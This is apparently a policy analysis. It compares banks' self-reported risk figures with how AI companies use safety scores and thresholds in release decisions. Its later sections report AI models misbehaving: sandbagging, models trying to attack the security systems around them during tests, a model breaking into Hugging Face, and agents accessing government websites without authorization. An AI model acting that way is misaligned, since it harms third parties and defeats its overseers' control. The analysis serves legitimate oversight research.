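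In O'Brien and Szerszen's data, most of the banks' VaRs before June 2007 were about twice as high as they needed to be, and losses almost never exceeded them. During the crisis, losses exceeded VaR on 2.7 to 4% of days at three of the banks, and on 5% and 10% of days at the other two. A rate of 10% means about 25 exceptions in 250 days, far into the red zone.

Over the whole period, the exception rate was close to the intended 1% at all but one bank. However, nearly all of the exceptions were clustered together, at a time when the banks were least able to absorb the losses.

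The earlier caution was partly an unintended effect of accounting, because banks counted fees as trading income but left them out of VaR. VaR reacted slowly mainly because banks estimated it from the previous one to five years of prices, about three years on average, so calm years kept the figure low after markets became turbulent. A standard statistical model that gave more weight to recent days was more accurate in both periods, though it also underestimated losses in the crisis.

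These results complicate the claim that banks took too much risk because low VaR figures reassured them. Before the crisis, VaR overstated banks' losses on ordinary days. A more accurate figure would have been lower, so banks that took as much risk as their VaR limits allowed could have taken larger positions.

But the figure could be too high for ordinary losses and still leave out the most important risks. Stulz cites UBS's report to shareholders on its large mortgage losses. The bank's early efforts to add up its exposure to risky mortgages left out its "super senior" positions, supposedly the safest slices of mortgage-backed securities. UBS had hedged these positions and in effect assumed that the hedges worked perfectly, so its models assigned them no risk.

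### How Goldman Sachs used VaR

VaR helped Goldman Sachs avoid the mortgage losses that other Wall Street firms were taking in mid-2007. David Viniar, the bank's chief financial officer, told Nocera that Goldman compared each business's profit or loss with its risk models every day, and that its mortgage business lost money for ten days in a row in December 2006.

The losses were small, so a count of VaR exceptions would probably have shown nothing wrong. But if gains and losses are equally likely, the chance of losing money every day in a given ten-day period is only 1 in 1,024. About 15 traders, risk managers and senior staff met for three hours to review every position. They looked at VaR and other models, discussed the traders' sense of the market, and decided to sell mortgage securities or hedge them.

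The streak alone could not have justified that decision, because a bank with 20 independent trading desks would see one this long about every five months by chance. The streak was useful because it led people to look more closely, and they had the authority to act on what they found.

Viniar had an interest in making Goldman's judgment look good, and one success does not prove that the method works. Goldman also struggled later in the crisis, when markets became illiquid and it had to counter rumors that it would fail next. Still, the case shows that a risk figure can lead a bank to take less risk. The difference at Goldman was that staff checked VaR against small daily losses instead of waiting for a large one.

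### The dispute over VaR

David Einhorn, a hedge fund manager, wrote that VaR was potentially catastrophic when it gave senior managers and regulators a false sense of security. He compared it to an air bag that works except in a crash. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader and author of *The Black Swan*, called VaR "a fraud". He argues that the rare losses VaR leaves out determine whether a bank survives, and that people who see a precise figure stop worrying about those losses.

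Aaron Brown, a former risk manager at Morgan Stanley, accepts that VaR is "a peacetime statistic" but thinks the 99% of days it covers matter too, because a firm that can't control its everyday risk won't have a business. He also finds VaR useful when it fails, since a run of losses larger than VaR means either the model is wrong or the market has changed. There is some evidence that banks' VaR figures were informative. O'Brien and Szerszen cite work by Philippe Jorion (who wrote a standard textbook on VaR) and others that found US banks' VaRs were related to the size of their trading gains and losses in the following quarter.

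Stulz argues that a huge loss does not prove that risk management failed. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management lost more than 70% of its capital in 1998. If its managers had correctly seen a 99% chance of gaining 25% that year and a 1% chance of losing 70%, the expected return would have been 24%, and they might reasonably have accepted the risk and then been unlucky. If the true chance of the loss was 25%, the expected return would have been only 1.25% and the investment would have been terrible. No one can tell from a single loss which of these was the case.

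That argument is correct, but it is a weaker defense of VaR after 2007, because the five banks that O'Brien and Szerszen studied had far too many exceptions, not just one unlucky day each. It is also hard to separate the measure from its misuse, as VaR's defenders try to do, because its main selling point was giving busy executives one number, and people were always likely to forget what that number left out. But Taleb goes too far in the other direction. Weatherstone and Viniar both learned something useful from VaR, and without it traders' limits would have depended more on their reputations.

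### Did VaR cause the extra risk-taking?

Banks had many other reasons to take more risk before 2008. Credit was cheap. Traders usually received a share of their profits but did not have to pay back losses. Large banks could expect some protection from governments. According to Nocera, the heads of Merrill Lynch and Citigroup also pushed for more risk because their firms were falling behind competitors in trading profits. Pay is not a complete explanation either. Stulz points out that top managers at Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers owned hundreds of millions of dollars of their firms' shares, so they stood to lose money too.

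To isolate the effect of VaR, researchers would need cases in which the figure changed but these other causes did not. The way banks calculate VaR should provide some. If a bank uses two years of past prices, its VaR can fall when a turbulent week drops out of the data, even if the market has not changed. Cheap credit or public guarantees could hardly explain why its traders then expanded their positions more than traders at banks that use longer data periods, if they did.

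Neither of the two main studies of banks' VaR figures includes this test. O'Brien and Szerszen had daily VaRs and trading results but not the banks' positions, and Adrian and Shin used quarterly figures for whole firms. Researchers could also check whether positions whose risk VaR understates grew fastest where pay depended on VaR. Guldimann, who was well placed to know, says that managers did build up such positions, but this is one person's account and gives no amounts.

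The Basel rules are another likely way that VaR led banks to take more risk, because they let a bank with a low VaR hold less capital. Nocera thinks that banks were badly short of capital in 2007 as a direct result. Alan Greenspan, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that capital requirements would have been much higher if the models had included periods of stress. Both claims are plausible, but a bank that needs less capital doesn't have to take more risk with the capital it has, and other requirements might have limited its risk anyway.

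Some of the extra risk was also visible in the figures. Nocera reports that VaR rose all over Wall Street during the boom, and Brown says that risk measures were getting worse in the two years before the crisis. If these banks had only taken the larger positions that calmer markets allowed, their VaR would have stayed roughly constant. They let it rise, so they were accepting more risk even by their own measure. Similarly, at the end of 1997 Long-Term Capital Management returned about 36% of its capital to investors, which would have raised its leverage by more than half if it kept the same trades. According to Stulz, its managers did this because they were unhappy with a 17% return.

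## Banks that measured their own risk

When a bank calculates its own capital requirement, a lower risk estimate lets it lend or trade more with the same funds. A hypothetical bank that has $8 billion of capital and must hold $8 for every $100 it lends can lend $100 billion. If its risk model cuts the requirement by 15%, to $6.80, it can lend about $118 billion. Lending the extra $18 billion is ordinary risk compensation if the loans have become safer, but if only the estimate has changed, the bank has 18% more exposure to loans that are as risky as before.

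Supervisors approve banks' risk models and check some of the results, which limits what banks can report. But a model depends on many estimates, such as how volatile an asset will be or how closely two assets move together, and a bank can often defend several different values.

### Trading risk at banks short of capital

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, tested whether banks understate their trading risk when they are short of capital. They collected 497 quarterly observations from 16 large commercial banks in the US, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. They compared each bank's equity at the start of a quarter with the number of days that quarter when it lost more than its reported VaR, known as exceptions.

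Counting exceptions separates misreporting from risk-taking. A bank that takes more risk and reports it honestly will have a higher VaR, but it should still average only one exception every 100 trading days, or about 0.63 a quarter.

When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, compared with an average of 0.54. This estimate controls for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all of them at once. A fairly modest understatement of VaR may explain the increase. If returns are normally distributed, a bank with 1.71 exceptions a quarter (0.54 plus 1.17) is reporting a VaR about 17% too low.

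An innocent explanation is that the financial crisis hurt some banks' equity and made their models fail at the same time. To test this, Begley and colleagues used the Basel rule that puts a bank in the yellow zone after five exceptions in a year. A bank has a strong reason to avoid a fifth exception but less reason to avoid a sixth, because by then it already faces much of the extra scrutiny. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. This supports the incentive explanation but doesn't settle it, since a bank with a bad model is also more likely to have crossed the threshold.

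Reported VaR normally rises after a volatile period, but it rose less at banks with little equity, which suggests that they chose assumptions about volatility that kept their reported risk lower. The study doesn't show whether these banks used the capital they saved to take larger positions.

### German loans under two sets of rules

A study of German lending comes closer to answering that question. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, large banks could use their own estimates of a borrower's chance of default to calculate how much capital they had to hold. Supervisors approved the models behind these estimates one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates affected its capital requirement for some loans but not others.

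Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used this delay to compare different banks' estimates for the same company in the same year, when one bank's loan was already under the new rules and another's was still waiting for approval to move to them. The estimates under the new rules, which affected required capital, were 22 to 29% lower. For a typical borrower, that would reduce required capital by 12.5 to 17.5%.

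The loans with lower estimates had similar or higher losses, and the banks charged similar or higher interest rates on them, so the banks' pricing apparently reflected risks that their reported estimates left out. By a rough calculation, if the capital requirement under the new rules had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for the loans.

Banks that adopted the new approach increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that did not. Regulators wanted some of this growth, because the rules were meant to favor safe borrowers and lending grew most to companies with low estimated risk. But the estimates for those companies were also the most understated. This is fairly good evidence that banks took on more exposure because they produced their own risk figures, though accurate estimates may also account for part of the 9%.

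Behn and colleagues found no significant drop in a borrower's estimated risk when an existing loan moved to the new rules, so bankers don't seem to have lowered their estimates for old loans. The understatement was worst for loans issued after the reform. The new incentive affected how well the models worked for these loans, much as Goodhart's law predicts. The understatement was also larger under the version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves.

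### Different estimates for the same borrower

American banks often share a large loan, and each estimates the borrower's chance of default. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that banks with less capital reported lower estimates than the other banks in the same loan.

An earlier version, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014), compares each bank's risk estimate with the median for the same loan, using 14,870 loans and credit lines from 15 banks between 2010 and 2013. One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median, and another's were 69% above it. When a bank's main capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimates were 0.07 percentage points lower, about a tenth of the typical estimate. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap in estimates between banks with low and high capital reached one percentage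 point, enough to change a typical loan's capital requirement by about a third.

The optimistic banks had lower capital ratios, but their low risk estimates are unlikely to be the cause, because a low estimate on its own raises a bank's capital ratio.

The pattern persisted when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, which suggests that it doesn't arise just because banks with little capital are more relaxed about risk. It was also stronger for large loans, where a low estimate saves more capital, and for private companies, about which outsiders know less. The study can't show which bank was right about a borrower, because it measures disagreement rather than defaults. Some of the banks were still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine their required capital, so their motive to report low estimates was less direct.

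### JPMorgan's new model

A single bank's records can show what happened after its risk figure changed. In 2013 the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, a report on huge losses at JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits. The office used one of its portfolios to trade credit derivatives, including the default insurance that Guldimann had worried about.

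In January 2012 the portfolio pushed the office over its VaR limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its own limit for four days. Senior managers, including the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase. On January 30 the office began using a new VaR model, and its reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach. The net face value of the portfolio's contracts grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion by the end of March. The portfolio eventually lost about $6.2 billion.

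JPMorgan later found that the new model relied on spreadsheets that staff filled in by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably halved the estimated volatility. In May the bank went back to the old model and corrected the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

The new model directly lowered the reported VaR and ended the breach. With the old model, the office would have had to sell positions, reduce its risk in some other way, or ask again for a higher limit. Staff had started work on the new model in 2011, so they did not invent it to escape the breach, but they pressed for quick approval once the limit became a problem.

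The model permitted the portfolio's growth but probably didn't cause most of it. In December 2011 the bank told the office to reduce the risk figure used to calculate its capital. Selling the riskiest positions would have been expensive, so the traders bought others meant to offset them. This plan came before the new model and led to much of the buying.

The office also had many warnings besides the VaR limit. It breached its risk limits and advisory levels more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, and managers largely ignored the breaches or raised the limits. In late February another of the bank's measures indicated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, but a risk manager dismissed the result as "garbage". The people who overrode these warnings had already overridden the VaR limit once, and might well have done so again.

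Still, the new model probably made the growth easier. News of the VaR breach had reached the chief executive, and ending the breach removed a reason for senior people to ask questions. We can't tell how much of the $6.2 billion would have been lost without the new model.

### Penalties, a better measure and a floor

In 2012, banks already faced a higher capital multiplier if they failed backtests, but this penalty was a weak deterrent. The bank above whose VaR is 17% too low would have about seven exceptions a year, which would raise its multiplier from 3 to 3.65. It would then hold 3.65 times 83% of its true VaR, or about 3.03 times the true VaR, which is almost exactly what an honest bank would have held all along. The bank therefore loses its capital saving only after the exceptions occur, if they occur at all. Begley and colleagues point out that this delay is valuable to a bank short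 of capital, because it may be able to raise money more cheaply later. Plosser and Santos cite a result from the economics of law enforcement that, to deter misreporting, the expected punishment must exceed the cost of honest reporting. They also note that the rules set no specific penalty for inaccurate credit models.

The Basel Committee's later rules for trading risk are tougher. A trading desk that has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level loses permission to use its own model and must use a standard formula.

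These rules also replace VaR with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days. If returns follow a normal distribution, the two measures are almost identical, with expected shortfall at 2.34 standard deviations and VaR at 2.33. They differ when rare losses are very large. The contract described earlier that insures against a rare default has a VaR of zero but an expected shortfall of about $790,000, so a trader would find it harder to hide. But the bank still estimates expected shortfall, and if its data contain no default, the estimate will leave out that loss too. The Committee requires banks to use data from a period of market stress, which helps only if the next crisis resembles an earlier one.

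The output floor limits how much a bank can gain from its models. Under the Committee's 2017 agreement, a bank's total risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines how much capital it needs, can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard formulas give. If the formulas give $100 billion and the bank's models give $50 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. If the models give $80 billion when an honest estimate would be $95 billion, the floor has no effect. When the floor sets the total, a bank has some reason to prefer the riskier of two loans that the standard formula treats alike. Regulators introduced internal models partly to remove that incentive.

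Basel agreements have no legal force until governments adopt them. The EU began phasing in the output floor in January 2025 and planned to reach 72.5% in 2030, but it postponed its new capital rules for trading risk to 2027. In the US, the largest banks currently calculate their capital using both standard formulas and internal models, according to Covington (2026).

In March 2026 US regulators proposed a single method for these banks. The proposal would remove the "advanced approaches", which rely on banks' own models (Federal Reserve, *Fact Sheet on Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework*, 2026). Banks could still use internal models for trading risk, in a version that builds on the Basel Committee's new rules (Debevoise, 2026). The US would not adopt the output floor. According to Wilkes's *Europe's next chore* (2026), this leaves the EU with difficult decisions about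 its own floor.

Comments on the US proposal closed on June 18, 2026, and Mayer Brown expected a final rule later that year, according to *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026). Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) reported in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that the proposal had no implementation deadline. Until a new rule takes effect, American banks' capital for trading risk still depends on VaR and the old multiplier.

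### From banks to AI developers

AI developers also produce many of the scores that limit them, and a bad result can lose them money by requiring stronger safeguards or delaying a release while a rival gains customers. If developers behave like banks, their scores will be most biased when a bad result would cost the most and when outsiders can check the least. The German banks apparently ended up with overly optimistic estimates without marking down their old loans, and a developer could get overly optimistic scores without falsifying anything, through many defensible choices about which tests to run and how thoroughly to probe the model.

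The bank studies don't show that AI developers do this. Anthropic, for example, has published a worse rating for its own models. But it would be much harder to catch a developer doing it. A trading desk's model is tested about 250 times a year, and even loans default often enough for researchers to check banks' estimates within a few years. Nobody can check a claim that a catastrophe is very unlikely by counting how often it turns out to be wrong.

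Two of the methods above can be used on AI without waiting for a catastrophe. Several independent teams could estimate the risk from the same AI model, as the American banks did for the same borrower. Comparing the estimates could show whether the developer's was consistently the lowest, though it wouldn't reveal the true risk. Researchers could also compare a developer's reported risk estimates with its behavior, as Behn and colleagues did with banks' interest rates. If a company rates an agent's risk as very low but won't let the agent use its own payroll system, the company may not fully believe the rating.

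## How safety scores enter release decisions at AI companies

At an AI company, a small group of people interprets test scores under rules the company wrote for itself, whereas regulators wrote the formula that turned a bank's VaR into a capital requirement. Some findings have firm consequences under the company's rules, such as that a model can carry out novel cyberattacks, but a score alone rarely determines whether a model is released.

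### From Astra's tests to its release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. For the first two kinds, a model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it. A model that reaches Critical for any kind also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

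OpenAI began its assessment of GPT-6 Astra with automated tests. Under the framework, staff should test a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, with the best tools available, because an attacker may find a way around the refusals. OpenAI decides in advance what score on each automated test would suggest a dangerous level of ability, and calls that score an "indicative threshold".

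Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version too, and it found and used two flaws that had not been public. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

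Under the framework, such results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for more tests. In August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and on September 1 it concluded that Astra had reached that level.

A second report to the group describes how the model could cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. Another test gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that it could release Astra because the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, though it planned to offer advanced cybersecurity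 work only to a small group of testers at first.

Refusals improved greatly, with the share of requests that got through falling from 41% to 8.5%. But if every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried eight times would have about an even chance of getting through at least once. The danger should be lower in practice, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI has classifiers and monitoring behind the refusals. Under the framework, staff are supposed to choose a pass mark for each safeguard, but OpenAI did not give one for refusals when it announced these results, so outsiders can't tell whether a 91.5% refusal rate passed comfortably or barely.

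Better safeguards thus allow OpenAI to release a more dangerous model. This is reasonable, but the added danger could offset much of the gain in safety. If "sufficiently minimize" means roughly the same remaining risk each time, and OpenAI always releases the most capable model that meets the standard, then it will use every improvement in safeguards to release a more capable model. A trader who always takes as much risk as a value-at-risk (VaR) limit allows does the same thing. The framework permits this behavior but doesn't require it.

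OpenAI is rewriting these rules. In 2025 it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it announced the rewrite only after it began to suspect that Astra had reached that level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company thought the framework, most of which dates from 2023, no longer fit the systems it was building. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promises a version that covers monitoring, alignment and security throughout training as well as at release.

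The April 2025 text is apparently still the latest published version of OpenAI's framework, though the company was still working on the framework in late September. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that staff write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November, the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

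### Ruling out a dangerous ability

Showing that a model can do something is much easier than showing that it can't. A few working attacks were enough to establish what Astra could do. A hundred failures would not have proved that it lacked the ability, because the testers might have given it poor tools or too little time. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's ability. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If OpenAI finds signs of this, its framework calls for either a testing method that overcomes the problem or a cautious upper estimate of the model's true score.

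For years, companies could avoid much of this difficulty by using easy tests, which are useful only while models fail them. A model that can't answer basic questions about viruses is very unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a dangerous ability. All 100 pass an easy test, and so do half of the other 900. A model that fails doesn't have the ability, while a model that passes has an 18% chance of having it (100 out of 550). A few years later, models have improved, and 95% of those without the dangerous ability pass too. A model that passes now has a 10.5% chance of having the ability, barely more than the 10% one would have assumed without a test. Only 45 of the 1,000 models fail, so the test rules out the ability in very few of them.

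The company then has to use harder tests, which cost more and take longer, or rely on judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research (Anthropic, 2026). It said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, so that its case for safety would not depend only on the model's lack of ability.

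Companies can also leave a margin for error. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", which are its capability thresholds, and lower "alert thresholds" that should go off before a model gets there. If a model would be dangerous at a score of 80, and models might gain 15 points between one full assessment and the next, an alert at 65 would leave just enough room. (These figures are invented, and Google also uses expert opinion to set its alerts.)

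When a model sets off an alert, Google studies how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. If Google judges that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. Changing it makes sense if the original test was too easy. However, NASA also had technical arguments each time it relaxed its standard for cracked turbine blades, so it would be worrying if Google raised the same threshold several times.

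A model that reaches none of Google's critical capability levels automatically counts as posing an acceptable risk for further development and deployment. A low score on dangerous capabilities therefore removes the developer's need to show that any safeguard works, which gives it a reason to test less thoroughly. In April 2026 Google added "tracked capability levels" for significant risks below the critical levels, so some models that would previously have passed automatically now need further review.

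Companies must also decide what to do while a model's risk level is unclear. OpenAI applied its strictest security requirements to work on Astra when it thought the model might have reached Critical, weeks before it was sure. Under this policy, a doubtful result is enough to put restrictions on the developer's work, which is safer than waiting for proof.

### How much remaining risk is acceptable

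Once a model has a dangerous ability, someone must decide whether the remaining risk is low enough. Google sets no numerical limit for this in its framework. For misuse, it tells staff to consider how well the safeguards work, how widely Google will deploy the model, what other public models can do, and how often similar incidents have occurred. If the model reaches a critical level of ability, staff must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Google acknowledges that these assessments will often be partly subjective.

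Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. The policy describes four capability thresholds but says that Anthropic can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed them. Instead, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report must explain whether the benefits to the world justify the risks.

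Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives most of its verdicts in words. Its case about misaligned models consists of eight main claims, including that harm from known misalignment is "low" and that unknown severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior is "very unlikely". Test results support these claims, but the report doesn't use a formula to derive its verdicts from them.

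When a company weighs risks against benefits, a new model that is just as dangerous as the last one but twice as useful has a stronger case for release. The company can therefore accept more risk without any improvement in safety. This can be the right decision, as with air travel, but Anthropic earns money from the same models whose benefits it estimates. The first version of its policy was stricter on paper. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, that version committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

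xAI relies much more on numbers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* names it as one of two companies, with Magic, whose policies put heavy emphasis on quantitative benchmarks. The framework xAI published in August 2025 set a maximum dishonesty rate of just under 50% on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will say things it believes to be false when it is under pressure to do so.

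With a numerical limit, outsiders can see whether a model passes, and a company will find it harder to explain away a bad result. But if the limit is near 50%, a model that lies 49% of the time passes just as one that lies 5% of the time does. If a model scores 20%, its developer could make the next one much less honest and still pass. A strict limit would allow less of this decline, but it would give developers a stronger incentive to train for the benchmark. Even xAI's limits may be less firm than they look, because its framework describes them as thresholds that the company "may utilize".

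### Who signs and what they publish

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide what to do and can reject them. A committee of the board oversees the leaders' decisions. Under OpenAI's framework, the group's recommendations should be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still dealing with the risk. This is sensible for most products, but it may make the group reluctant to recommend a long delay.

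At Anthropic, staff experts draft the risk report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment can go ahead. They normally tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that elects some of its directors) after approving the report, so neither has to agree beforehand.

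For major releases, OpenAI promises to disclose its capability tests and its reasons for deploying the model, along with information about safeguards if the model is above High. Anthropic publishes its risk reports with some passages removed, and at least 200 employees see the full version. Its reports don't come out with each release, so it also promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. For some internal models, it has 30 days to publish an analysis after judging that they pose much greater risks than earlier ones. Staff could therefore be using such a model for several weeks before the public learns about its risks.

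### Which scores bind

The table sets out where a good result allows more exposure under each framework and where a bad one restricts it.

| Evidence | A good result | A bad result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's capability tests | The advisory group may recommend no further action | At High, no release without adequate safeguards; at Critical, no further development without them |
| OpenAI's safeguard tests | The group can recommend release | The group can ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or narrower access |
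| Google's capability tests | The risk counts as acceptable | An alert leads to closer study; a critical level requires safeguards |
| Anthropic's risk report | The chief executive and responsible scaling officer can approve their plans | No automatic stop in most cases, but the company must explain why the benefits justify the risk |

The restrictions cover less than they seem to. For example, when a Google model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google must reduce the risk of misuse before releasing the model to outsiders, but not before its own staff use it or develop it further. It must still protect the model from theft.

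At OpenAI and Google, scores inform the finding that a model has crossed a threshold, but only the finding is binding. People concluded that Astra was Critical after looking at several tests, not just its 100% score on ExploitBench, and that conclusion obliged OpenAI to have stronger safeguards. Astra's refusal rate also informed a decision without settling it. xAI's limit on dishonesty comes closest to making a score binding by itself.

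Other scores accompany a release decision but are not formal criteria for it. For example, none of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy depends on Claude Mythos 5's record result for prompt injection. Customers may still take more risks because of such a score, and could give the model access to more of their data. But the score is much weaker evidence about why the company released the model than a score tied to a threshold would be.

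### When rivals are less careful

All three frameworks let a company consider marginal risk, the risk its model adds to what other models already pose. If a rival has released an equally capable model with no safeguards, strict safeguards on a second model will inconvenience honest users and do little to stop attackers. Anthropic adds that if only careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

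OpenAI's clause lets it relax its own requirements if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase overall risk, and OpenAI must publicly acknowledge it and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Requiring stronger safeguards than the other developer's stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful company. But if that developer has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could weaken its own a great deal and still meet this requirement, so most of the protection comes from the limit on overall risk, which OpenAI itself assesses.

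Google's clause is looser. It tells staff that the marginal risk of releasing a Google model is "likely low" if similar models have few safeguards. The clause itself doesn't require Google to announce that it has used this argument or to stay ahead of the other developer. It applies to misuse, where the argument is strongest because attackers could use another company's unsafe model instead. That model's existence doesn't make a misaligned model inside Google less dangerous. For security against theft, though, Google also accepts protection that matches what other developers give similar models.

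Anthropic makes it harder to justify going ahead on the basis of marginal risk. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report. If the company relies partly on marginal risk and the industry's overall risk is high, the report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the marginal risk is small.

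The main problem with marginal risk is that every company can use the same argument. Suppose five companies offer models that are equally useful to an attacker, who needs only one. If one company improves its safeguards, the attacker uses another model, so each company can truthfully say that its own model adds almost nothing to the danger. Yet most of the danger would disappear if all five improved their safeguards. Banks made a similar error when each assumed in its risk model that its own sales couldn't affect market prices.

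In its policy, Anthropic tries to deal with this by making commitments that depend on what its rivals do. The two strongest commitments apply to "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, delaying if necessary. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to catch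 up, but it doesn't have to delay anything.

Neither promise to delay applies if a competitor is close behind and its safeguards are weak or Anthropic can't tell how good they are. This is probably the most likely situation, given how closely the leading companies compete. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then, but its leaders would decide. The duty to delay when it is ahead also ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A rival's strong capability results could therefore allow Anthropic to go ahead with a model even though the model had become no safer.

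## What AI companies did when models neared a threshold

Since May 2025, several AI companies have had to decide how to handle a model that was near or past a threshold. Sometimes they added safeguards, limited access or stopped training. Sometimes they went ahead while critics argued that the companies' own rules required more, and Anthropic rewrote its rule. The restraint usually lasted weeks or months, and written thresholds were only part of the reason for it.

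### Models that companies held back

The clearest case of a threshold working as intended is Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's policy at the time required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for any model that could help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that Opus 4 was below that threshold, so it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards, without proof that the model was above it. These included classifiers that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic says the policy gave it a reason to build stronger safeguards, and that it could do so at reasonable cost.

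In April 2026, Anthropic let only a handful of organizations use Claude Mythos Preview, but a threshold is less clearly the reason in this case. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, later said it had held Mythos back for four months. The public version came less than three months after the limited release, so Amodei was presumably counting from an earlier date. By April, Anthropic's policy no longer included a promise to pause or, according to GovAI, any references to cyber operations. If Anthropic was mainly worried about hacking, no threshold in its policy required it to wait.

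*OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and in its first pause it stopped some of its work on the model. By August 18 it had also paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold. It also required new monitoring for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Constantin, this monitoring raises the computing power needed for that training by roughly 20%, so OpenAI can do about a sixth less of it with the same chips.

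However, OpenAI also attributed the pause to the July incident in which one of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) presents the pause mainly as a response to that incident. OpenAI might have paused even if Astra had done badly on every hacking test.

The restrictions on Astra did not last long. OpenAI had launched it by September 11, about a month after slowing work on it for safety reasons. People were using it so heavily that a shortage of computing power was limiting its use, and the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

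OpenAI paused training again from September 20 to October 1, after disclosing that some of its agents had gone beyond their instructions and accessed government websites without authorization. It now runs its frontier training without live internet access. On September 28 it also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had become more persistent in completing tasks. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quoted Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In that statement, Jain did not say what the bar was or how far the model had fallen short. Meanwhile, OpenAI was extending the original Astra to its always-on agents.

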